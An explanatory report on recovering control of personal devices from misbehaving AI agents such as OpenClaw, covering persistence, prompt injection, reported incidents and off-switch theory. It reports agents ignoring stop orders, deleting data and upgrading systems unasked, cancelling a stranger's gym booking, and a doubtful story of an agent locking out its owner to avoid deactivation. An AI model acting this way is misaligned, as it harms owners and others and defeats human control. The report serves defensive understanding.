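# Recovering control of a personal device from a misbehaving AI agent

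## What an agent on a personal device consists of, and what being locked out means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending email, over many steps. On a personal computer or phone, it usually works with the device owner's files, passwords and accounts. This access makes the agent useful, but it also means that a fault, or an outsider who steers the agent, can leave the owner unable to stop it and sometimes unable to log in. Recovering control means stopping the agent, getting back into the device and accounts, and clearing out what the agent left behind.

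OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025, is a good worked example because it is popular and its developers publish detailed documentation. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars are bookmarks and measure interest rather than installations. OpenClaw is a harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a schedule, and it has no model of its own.

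### The parts, and what survives

An owner whose agent is misbehaving will probably try closing the program, then restarting the device, then uninstalling. The table shows what each step does to each part of OpenClaw on a Mac, using the uninstaller's default choices.

| Part | Quitting the app | Restarting the device | Uninstalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a company's servers | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
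| Model on the device | Separate program, may keep running | Files stay | Files stay |
| Gateway (the harness's core program) | Stops in a fresh setup, continues in background mode | Returns with the app, or at login in background mode | Background service goes, but the app stays and can start a gateway again |
| Tools and skills | Stop with the gateway | Return with the gateway | Skill files stay |
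| Memory and instruction files | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Timed wake-ups | Pause if the gateway stops | Resume with the gateway | Stored jobs stay |
| Start-up entry | Stays | Starts the gateway again | Goes |
| Stored tokens | Stay | Stay | Stay, and keep working |

The model chooses the agent's actions. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, notes that OpenClaw typically relies on an outside company's model, such as Claude or GPT, and may send it the owner's messages, files and emails as context. The harness can also use a model on the owner's machine, through programs such as Ollama or LM Studio, although the automatic Mac setup described in OpenClaw's *Onboarding overview* tries those last. If the model runs on a company's servers, cutting the internet connection stops the agent from choosing new actions, but any command already under way continues. An agent with a local model can keep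 working offline.

The gateway passes messages between the owner, the model and the tools. Closing a window on a Mac usually leaves the application running, so the owner has to quit the app itself, and even that may not stop the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, a fresh setup starts and stops the gateway with the app, but an owner can choose to keep it running in the background. In that mode launchd, the part of macOS that supervises background programs, keeps the gateway running after the app quits. An older page, OpenClaw's *Gateway lifecycle on macOS*, describes background running as the default, with the gateway starting at every login and restarting after every crash. Someone who installed OpenClaw early may therefore have background running turned on without having chosen it.

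On Linux, OpenClaw's installer tries to keep the gateway running after the owner logs out, according to its older setup reference. On Windows, a scheduled task launches the gateway through a script that opens no window, so there is nothing on screen to close. On a Mac, the gateway may come back if the owner kills only its process, because the app restarts a crashed gateway after 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. The app stops trying at the fifth rapid failure.

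Persistence is the programmer's term for anything that makes a program start again after someone stops it. In OpenClaw it is an ordinary convenience feature, the same kind that lets a backup program run unattended.

Tools carry out actions on the machine that the model requests in text. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can execute arbitrary shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and write files, use network services and send messages. On a single-owner installation it runs commands without asking for approval, which the developers say is intentional. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that, as a result, an instance on a personal machine can by default reach all the local files, credentials and services. They ran their own test agents on isolated virtual machines instead.

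Owners can add skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that other people publish. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, found that third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly into its lasting memory. Stopping the gateway also stops the tools, but it does not undo their effects, such as deleted files. Other programs that the agent installed or tasks that it scheduled through its shell are not part of OpenClaw, so the uninstaller is unlikely to remove them.

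The agent's memory consists largely of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists a file of operating instructions and a file for persona and tone, both of which load at the start of every session, plus daily logs and an optional file of long-term notes. Another optional file can hold a checklist that runs whenever the gateway starts. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent can edit these files, including its own operating instructions. A bad instruction that gets into them still steers the agent after a restart, even if nobody has typed anything new.

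Timed wake-ups let the agent act when nobody has written to it, so an agent that looks idle may act again at its next scheduled time. The version that Shapira and colleagues used had a "heartbeat" in which the gateway prompted the model, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist and deal with whatever needed attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the current form, an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". First-time setup creates this job, normally with the same 30-minute interval. If the owner deletes it, restarting the gateway does not bring it back, but the owner has to delete any other scheduled jobs separately.

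An agent also has tokens, stored digital passes that let a program use an account without the password. OpenClaw keeps its logins for models and chat services in its own folders. According to its older setup reference, it saves API keys (long passwords that programs use to reach paid services) as plain text by default. The project warns that an agent with file or shell tools can read any plain-text credential within its reach. Session transcripts also stay on disk and can contain passwords the owner pasted into a chat.

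Deleting a token from the laptop does not affect copies stored elsewhere. Anyone who has a copy can generally keep using it until the token expires or the issuing service revokes (cancels) it.

Uninstalling an agent therefore may not remove all of it. The prompt described in OpenClaw's *Uninstall* preselects only the background service, so credentials, memory and the app stay unless the owner selects them too. If the owner deletes the command-line program first, the service can keep running with no OpenClaw command left to stop it. *Uninstall* includes separate manual instructions for this situation.

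### Four degrees of lockout

An owner is locked out when they can no longer use the normal way into the agent, the device or an account. In the mildest form, the agent ignores messages but everything else still works. This happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, in February 2026, when OpenClaw began deleting her email in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She could still control the computer, but the chat channel failed because a chat message only works if the harness delivers it and the model acts on it.

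A lockout is worse when the owner cannot log in to the device. An agent could cause this by changing the password, deleting the user account, or damaging the system so that it cannot reach the login screen. It usually needs administrator rights to do this, and owners sometimes grant them. Some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had these rights.

An owner can also lose accounts while the device still works. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the mailbox, or an attacker who has stolen the mailbox's token, can receive those links. Losing the main email account therefore tends to endanger the others.

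In the most severe case, the device itself is locked by encryption, device management or firmware. Encryption makes the storage unreadable without a key. The owner can still erase the machine and use it again, but the files are lost unless a backup exists. Device management software lets an administrator set rules on a device and lock or wipe it remotely, so anyone with the administrator's login can do the same. Firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system, can prevent the device from starting from a repair disk. Phones also have an account lock (Apple's Activation Lock, Android's Factory Reset Protection), which makes a wiped device unusable without the account previously signed in on it. Wiping is the standard remedy for a badly compromised phone, but an owner who has lost access to the Apple or Google account may be unable to use the phone afterward.

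### Three causes

The simplest cause is a mistake. The model misreads or loses track of an instruction, or picks a clumsy method, as when an agent in *Agents of Chaos* disabled its own email client while trying to protect a secret. No one is working against the owner, and ending the process usually stops the problem, though it doesn't undo damage already done.

An attacker can also hijack an agent with hostile text, usually through prompt injection, which OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* defines as crafting a message that manipulates the model into unsafe action. This works because the owner's orders and the material the agent reads both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. The attacker doesn't need to be able to message the agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose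 information. Emails and attachments can also contain such instructions.

OpenClaw's developers cite a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user, so these rates exclude harmful actions that the agent did not hide. Even at a 0.5% success rate, 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success if they were independent. The developers add that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have got past state-of-the-art defences more than 80% of the time.

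A hijacking can also outlast the text that caused it. Wang and colleagues describe how poisoned memory keeps shaping an agent's behaviour long after the original source has disappeared. Some victims never chose to run OpenClaw. Krebs on Security reports that in January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used an AI tool to sort such reports. The attacker exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update, which put OpenClaw on thousands of machines, with full system access and without consent.

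The remaining cause is an agent that pursues its task against the owner's wishes. The model receives the order to stop but carries on because stopping would leave the task unfinished. It might also take steps that keep it running, such as adding a start-up entry. This can look just like a mistake, because in both cases the owner types "stop" and the work continues. During an incident, the owner usually cannot tell which cause is at work, so it is safer to assume that somebody has copied the tokens and that the memory files are unreliable.

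### The three jobs of recovery, and one rule

Recovery means stopping the agent, regaining access to the device and accounts, and then removing the agent and revoking its tokens. Stopping the agent usually comes first because damage accumulates while it runs. Removing the agent without revoking its tokens leaves the accounts open to anyone who copied a token.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* has a similar order: contain, rotate (replace the passwords and keys), audit. The first step is to quit the Mac app, if it supervises the gateway, or terminate the gateway process. The procedure doesn't include messaging the agent, but it also has no step for regaining access. It assumes the owner can still log in, so it covers only the mildest lockout.

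For all three jobs, a recovery route must not depend on anything the agent controls. Engineers call such a route out-of-band control. An owner can check a route by tracing what it passes through. A "stop" message fails because it passes through the gateway and the model. A reset link fails if it goes to a mailbox the agent can read. A code texted to the owner's phone may also be exposed, because OpenClaw can connect to Apple's Messages and may see the code on a Mac that receives the owner's texts. Holding down the power button meets the condition because it relies on hardware alone. Changing a password from a clean device, meaning a second phone or computer that the agent has never had access to, also meets it, provided that the confirmation goes somewhere the agent cannot read.

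Safety settings inside the harness deserve the same suspicion. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns a list of settings that the model was not supposed to change. The list omitted some newer settings, so a hijacked model could save changes to how the program ran commands or used the network. The audit step in OpenClaw's incident guide has a related weakness. It relies on logs and a checking command on the same machine where the agent had shell access, so a clean result is mild reassurance at best.

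### Where the evidence comes from

Direct evidence is thin. OpenClaw is about a year old, and the record consists mostly of owners' own accounts, vendors' instructions and laboratory tests. An owner's account can establish that a failure happens but not how often, vendors' instructions describe intended behaviour, and laboratory agents work under conditions that researchers chose. Older problems are better documented. Records of malware show how well people clean a machine, those of phone theft show how people get back into locked devices and accounts, and those of device management show what happens when someone locks or wipes devices remotely. Theoretical work on off switches adds reasons why a system might resist being stopped, but its models are much simpler than any real agent. Applying evidence from the older problems to agents is reasonable where the mechanism is the same, since a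 start-up entry or a stolen token works the same way whoever uses it. The evidence is a weaker guide to behaviour, because most malware follows a fixed program and a phone thief has the phone in hand, whereas an agent may read the owner's messages about removing it and choose its next step accordingly.

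## Reported cases of people losing control of their own agents

Most public stories about runaway personal agents start with a post by the owner, which journalists then pick up. Five of the six cases below are probably true in outline. The sixth, the only one in which an agent supposedly shut its owner out on purpose, may well be a stunt.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, where it could run commands to search and delete her email, and she sent it instructions from her phone. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. In February 2026 she had it work on her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed.

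Yue's explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), is that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email it reads uses some of that space. When the window fills, the harness compacts the older material by replacing it with a shorter summary. The summary kept the job of clearing the inbox but left out Yue's condition that the agent wait for approval.

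A screenshot that Willison describes shows the Meta executive's attempts to stop her agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. In a later exchange, which The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

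Compaction explains why the agent lost the condition, but not why four new messages had no effect. Perhaps the harness held them until the model finished its current run, or the model processed them and continued anyway. Readers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* said that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", which presumably means the harness stops the agent without passing the message to the model. Yue never sent that word on its own. If the readers are right, she could have stopped the agent from her phone, but only if she had known to send "stop" by itself.

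Afterwards the agent added a rule to its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. Text in that file survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. But the rule is only an instruction to the model, and the agent could delete mail as easily as before.

The case is fairly well documented. Yue reported it under her own name, published timestamped screenshots and called it a "rookie mistake", an embarrassing admission for someone in her job. The figure of hundreds of emails is less certain because it comes from the agent.

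### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used OpenClaw to send himself a news digest every morning. At the end of January 2026, he gave it access to iMessage. It then sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts at random, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

The full story, which also ran as The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), leaves out what set off the flood, what Boyd tried and how it ended, though he later patched the program's code himself. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people, and blamed most security breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines. Nobody who replied in the story disputed that the flood happened. The case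 is reasonable evidence that an agent with messaging access can flood its owner's contacts with messages, but it doesn't show how to stop one.

A blogger at Boxmining had a milder version of the problem. He had moved his agent from WhatsApp to Discord and thought he had cut the WhatsApp link. While he slept, the agent tried to restore the link, and each message from his girlfriend triggered an automated pairing request in reply. The account is undated and no other source confirms it, but the fault is plausible because unlinking a phone number doesn't necessarily remove the connection from the harness's settings.

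An agent can also harm other people when its owner has not lost control of it. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that was working on a gym booking in Australia. The agent had found that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list. The cancellation went through, and the agent told its owner that they had moved from fourth place to third.

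### A wiped drive and a desktop that would not start

Some failures are over before the owner can intervene. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, was using Google's Antigravity, a tool in which an agent writes software, to build a program for sorting his photos. He told The Register that he was not a developer (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025). He had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking.

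On 27 November 2025, a Google Antigravity agent trying to clear a project's temporary files ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache* (2026). On Windows, that command deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt, and here the folder was the entire D: drive. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the user's attempts to recover them largely failed, but he had most of them on another drive.

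Tassos published a video of the agent's console, and Google told The Register that it knew of the report and was investigating, but did not confirm the cause. The agent's apology attracted a lot of attention but proves little, since a model can produce a fluent account of its own error even when that account is wrong. The Register also mentions an earlier case in which Replit, another AI coding service, deleted a customer's production database and said it could not restore the data. The customer recovered the data with an ordinary rollback. An owner should therefore check the backups before believing an agent's claim that data is permanently lost.

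An earlier case, in 2024, left a computer unusable. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a home-made agent that let Anthropic's Claude run commands from his laptop. He asked it to find his desktop on the network and connect to it through SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer remotely. Then he walked away and forgot about it.

Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes Shlegeris's account in full. After ten minutes, he found that the agent had connected to his desktop and, without being asked, begun upgrading software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It then edited the settings for GRUB, the program that loads the kernel at start-up. Shlegeris was amused enough to let it continue, and the desktop no longer booted.

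He could easily have interrupted the agent but chose not to, so this was never a struggle for control. The incident still left him unable to log in to his machine. Neowin's article doesn't cover whether or how he repaired it.

The evidence is Shlegeris's own post. Neowin reported that he had asked the agent to update software, but he wrote that he had asked it only to make a connection. By his account, the agent took on a task he hadn't assigned, which is more worrying than doing an assigned task badly.

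### OpenClaw installed through Cline

The attack on the coding assistant Cline installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who had not asked for it. The attacker had obtained a token for publishing Cline on npm, a registry from which programmers download packages, and used it to publish an altered version. The maintainers' advisory, republished as GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), dates this release to 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026. The altered release was identical to the legitimate version except for one added instruction, which installed the latest OpenClaw as soon as Cline was installed.

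The Linux news site LWN (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before the package was removed. The number of people affected was probably lower, since automated systems also download packages. The added instruction did not connect OpenClaw to a model, so many of these copies were probably idle. The danger was that a program with broad powers was now installed on the machine, and someone could configure it.

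The remedy, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, is to update Cline to version 2.4.0 or later, check for an unexpected copy of OpenClaw, and remove it with npm's uninstall command. That should be enough for a copy that was never set up. If someone had set OpenClaw up, the user would have to remove its background service first.

This is the best documented of the six cases. The maintainers admitted an embarrassing failure, and The Hacker News (2026) reproduces the line of code from their advisory. There is much better evidence of what reached the machines than of what it did there.

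### The Moltbook agent and the unplugged Raspberry Pi

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post and humans are officially only allowed to watch. It opened in late January 2026, and most of the agents on it ran on OpenClaw. Within days, a story spread that one of them, u/sam_altman, had supposedly locked out its owner. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the owner Waldemar in *Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the site's first weekend.

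As the story goes, Waldemar ran the agent on a friend's Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and gave it the goal of saving the environment. The agent flooded Moltbook with comments urging other agents to save water by writing less. When people complained, Waldemar tried to stop it in chat but got no response. He couldn't log in over SSH either, and wrote on X that he was locked out. A post then appeared under the agent's name, stating that the agent had put the planet's survival above his administrator privileges and could not accept the risk of deactivation. After about four hours, the friend answered the phone and unplugged the Raspberry Pi.

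If true, this is the only one of the six cases in which an agent worked against its owner to keep running. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* reported the story with the word "allegedly". One reader asked whether there was convincing evidence that it wasn't a prank.

Some evidence supports the claim. The account was real, and Alexander saw it spamming hundreds of posts. He describes the comments as attempts to trick other agents into turning themselves off, which could fit the goal of saving resources. Waldemar maintained that the agent had acted independently. An agent with administrator rights can also lock someone out of a Raspberry Pi with a command or two, by changing a password or turning off SSH. Shlegeris's agent did more than that in 2024, when it edited a boot configuration.

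Alexander said "there's no way" the story was true and called it performance art. He thought it required far more intelligence and initiative than any other OpenClaw agent had shown, and he doubted that anyone would tell an agent to "save the environment". His doubt about the prompt is weak, since Moltbook was full of agents following silly prompts. His doubt about the agent's abilities is stronger. Changing one password is easy, but this agent supposedly recognised that its owner wanted to stop it, worked out which routes he would try, closed them and then explained itself in public. Alexander found that other agents on the site kept starting projects and rarely followed them through.

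The claim in the retellings that Waldemar lost access to all his accounts is also shaky, since he was posting on X throughout. Taking over an email or social media account usually means getting past the service's own checks, and the agent would have had to do this for each account.

The agent's announcement is the least useful evidence, because Waldemar could have told the agent to write it or written it himself. A stranger could also have posted it, since 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post as it. Willison made a similar point in February about another OpenClaw agent, which had published an attack on a programmer who rejected its code. He thought an agent might do that on its own, but added that a person could easily prompt it to do so while keeping full control.

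The failure could also have an ordinary cause, since an overloaded Raspberry Pi can stop answering chat and drop remote logins without anyone changing a setting. Waldemar may have had a real technical problem and embellished it, or started a joke that went further than he intended.

Better evidence should have existed. The Raspberry Pi's login records would show whether a password or an SSH setting had changed, and when. OpenClaw's saved transcripts would show which commands the model had requested, and online services normally send a notice when a password changes. The accounts by Alexander and the Center for AI Safety include none of these records, so the story depends on posts that Waldemar could have written or prompted.

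### Other viral posts from Moltbook

Several other famous Moltbook posts have proved unreliable. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to 9to5Mac's *Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising*, he linked two to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist.

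People could easily pose as AI agents on Moltbook. Fortune (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found roughly 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and no mechanism for checking whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that describes even the posts bots wrote as closer to puppetry than autonomy.

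*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish accounts directed by people from those acting on their own. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent acting on its own should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, this method classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

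Li then traced six viral themes to the earliest post or comment that mentioned them. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Hostility to humans, the theme closest to the lockout story, began with an account in the unclear range. The theme's share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents.

These results make human involvement likely across much of the site, but the method has problems. The timing scores were unrelated to Li's other signs of human influence, such as promotional wording, so the case for them depends largely on the shutdown. Li argues that human-run accounts came back first because the autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log them in again. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts this by attributing a rise in autonomous accounts after the restart to those agents needing no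 manual reconfiguration. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 61 days of Moltbook data, is more cautious and says it cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

Li's method would not settle the u/sam_altman case because it uses the timing of posts and ignores comments, where this agent spammed. Even proof that a person had prompted the spam would not show what happened on the Raspberry Pi.

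The lockout was more likely staged or heavily embellished than real, because people were behind so many of the site's other sensations and the records are missing. It should not serve as evidence that agents lock people out on purpose. Pulling the plug would have stopped the agent whether it was defying instructions, following them or merely overloaded. But it would not have restored a changed password, and a start-up entry could have restarted the agent when the power returned.

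Moltbook carried a more ordinary risk for owners, which was that their agents' instructions could be altered. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that agents could join the Church of Molt, a mock religion, by running an installation command that overwrote their persona files and memory with the church's text. The study concludes that probably no such text spread successfully from agent to agent on the site, despite several attempts.

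### The cases compared

| Case | Degree of lockout | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | None, but an unwanted agent | Trusting an official update | Updating Cline and uninstalling OpenClaw |
| Antigravity | None, but a wiped drive | File recovery | A backup of most files on another drive |
| Boyd | None reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yue | Agent ignored chat | Four messages from her phone | Killing the processes at the computer |
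| Shlegeris | Device would not start | Restarting | Not reported |
| u/sam_altman (doubtful) | Device and accounts, as claimed | Chat and remote login, as claimed | Unplugging the computer, as claimed |

Yue's case is the only one here with solid evidence of an owner struggling to stop an agent and then succeeding. It shows that chat instructions can fail to stop an agent and that ending its processes at the machine can work. It does not show that ending the processes would work against an agent that was set to launch at start-up or had already changed the login password.

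Neither owners' accounts nor incident databases can show how often people lose control of their agents. The databases mostly collect cases the press has covered, and sometimes add them late. The AI Incident Database created its Antigravity entry on 28 March 2026, four months after the deletion. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, an entry in the OECD's automated news monitor, has an AI-generated summary that combines deleted emails, deleted hard drive data and a flaw that let malicious websites hijack agents. A count of entries would treat all of these as one incident.

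Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents are in use, which nobody has measured reliably. Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations are no substitute. The people in these stories are unusual too. Yue and Shlegeris work in AI safety and Boyd is a software engineer, so they could recognise what had happened and knew where to report it. Someone with less experience might take a dead laptop to a repair shop and never learn that an agent had broken it. Missed cases like that would make the published number too low, while hoaxes make it too high, and nobody can yet tell which effect is larger.

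## What makes an off switch work: theory and engineering rules

Designers of factory machinery have long had to decide how a stop should work and what it must not depend on. Many of their rules also suit an AI agent that, like Yue's, keeps working after its owner tells it to stop.

### Emergency stops on machines

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. According to *Stop Categories*, by the robot arm maker Universal Robots, category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the robot to an orderly stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops the robot but leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency, presumably because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

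Suppose an agent is moving photos to an external drive by copying each one and then deleting the original. Holding down the power button is a category 0 stop. It may leave one photo half-copied, though the original is probably still there because the agent deletes it only after copying. The owner may also lose recent changes not yet written to disk.

A category 1 stop would let the software finish the current photo, close its files and exit. An ordinary request to quit works this way, but a program can ignore it, and a misbehaving agent can do more harm in the extra time. A sensible version has a deadline, after which the operating system ends the program by force. Even then, a copying command that the agent started may continue as a separate program.

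The equivalent of category 2 is a pause. The agent stops moving photos but keeps its tokens and memory, and a new message or a scheduled job can restart it. A pause is fine for checking a plan but not for stopping an agent that is deleting things.

Cutting the power makes sense during a mass deletion, because one damaged file is a smaller loss than the hundred the agent might delete next. It is riskier during an operating system upgrade, because it could leave the computer unable to start.

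An emergency stop also has to be easy to trigger. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, documentation for motor drives, requires that one person's manual action be enough to trigger it. A stop that makes the owner find a settings page, log in and confirm by email would not meet that requirement.

### Trusted paths and dead-man's switches

Another weakness of an on-screen stop button is that any program can draw one. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* warns of malware that imitates the Windows sign-in box to capture passwords. The defence is to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before signing in. Microsoft's documentation for Windows 2000 explains that only Windows responds to that combination, so a fake sign-in box cannot intercept it. On devices with a volume-down button, people can instead press that and the power button together. Security engineers call this a trusted path, a connection that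 assures people they are dealing with the real operating system.

Ctrl+Alt+Delete also helps the owner of an agent, because the screen that follows comes from Windows, whereas a message saying that the agent has stopped could come from the agent itself. The owner can then open Task Manager to end programs, or shut the computer down. Linux has a comparable combination using the SysRq key, which can kill programs or restart a frozen machine, although many versions restrict it. A trusted path guarantees only that the key press reaches the operating system, which an agent with administrator rights may have altered.

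A dead-man's switch lets a machine run only while someone keeps giving permission, so it works even if nobody notices a problem. If a train driver collapses and releases the pedal, the brakes come on. OpenClaw's scheduled wake-ups have the opposite default, since the agent keeps acting until someone turns them off.

Short-lived tokens apply the same idea to accounts. An email service might issue a token that expires after an hour, and any copies expire with it. But many services also issue a refresh token, which a program can automatically exchange for new short-lived tokens. An agent that holds a refresh token can therefore renew its own permission.

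In a real dead-man's switch, the owner has to renew the agent's access token, perhaps through a daily approval on a phone the agent cannot reach. The agent then loses access whenever the owner forgets or is on a long flight, and an owner who sees the same prompt every day may start approving it without looking. An expired token also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files on the laptop itself.

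### The Off-Switch Game

An agent that can run commands may be able to disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to do so, using a model with one human and one robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

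Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete an old folder. Deletion is worth +10 to the owner if the folder is junk and −20 if it isn't, and the agent estimates a 0.6 chance that it is. Deleting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. An owner who is always right will approve only if the folder is junk, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent therefore does best by leaving both the decision and the switch to the owner.

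Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. The decision gives the robot information it lacks, so a robot whose goal is to help has no reason to avoid being switched off.

Real owners make mistakes. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the folder is junk, and the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deleting without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Asking is worth 0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 20, which simplifies to 9.5 − 10.5e. Once e exceeds about 0.095, deleting without asking has the higher expected value for the owner.

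| Agent's confidence that the folder is junk | Value of deleting without asking | Value of asking | Owner's error rate at which asking stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% (the agent then switches itself off) |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it takes for the owner to lose control. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the model, also finds that the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's wishes.

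*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human's error rate to differ between good and bad actions, and the direction of the error matters a lot. In the 95% example, 9.5 of the 10.5 comes from blocking a harmless deletion and only 1 from approving a harmful one. An owner who errs only by pressing stop too readily gives this agent a reason to bypass the switch once the error rate reaches about 10.5%, while one who errs only by approving bad deletions never does. This is awkward, because a worried owner should be able to press stop on a hunch.

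Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler an off switch. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. An agent that is wrongly sure of its task could withhold the off switch from a laptop's adult owner in the same way.

### What can go wrong when a switch needs the agent's cooperation

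The result depends on the agent knowing roughly what it might be wrong about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the robot a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it count a large loss as a gain. In 5% of games, the faulty robot ignores the order to shut down and loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the human can gain in the rest of the game.

Carey then adds a hard-coded override that shuts the robot down regardless of what it calculates, and the human's expected payoff is now 0.9. The loss returns if the robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work. Carey argues for relying on one small, verified shutdown module because such a module is much easier to get right than the robot's entire understanding of what people value.

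Even a correctly built agent with a perfectly rational owner may have a reason not to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. The agent knows which system the code is for, but only the owner knows which one the computer runs. Code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new system crashes a computer running the old one.

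If the agent always waits, it and the owner can average at most 1. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. The agent could always defer if it could tell the owner everything it knew, but Garber and colleagues also found that a limited exchange of information can make it defer less.

The owner's answer may also reach the agent garbled, as Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to the owner, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. On those figures, if the assistant mixed up "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, it would do better to book without asking.

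A designer could instead make obedience outrank the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference and a working off switch so much weight that no gain on the task can outweigh them. In the one-step version, the agent always waits for the human's decision, however confident the agent is and however unreliable the human is. But Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever stop accepting correction, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible. A guarantee about the original design is of little use to an owner if an attacker may have changed the agent.

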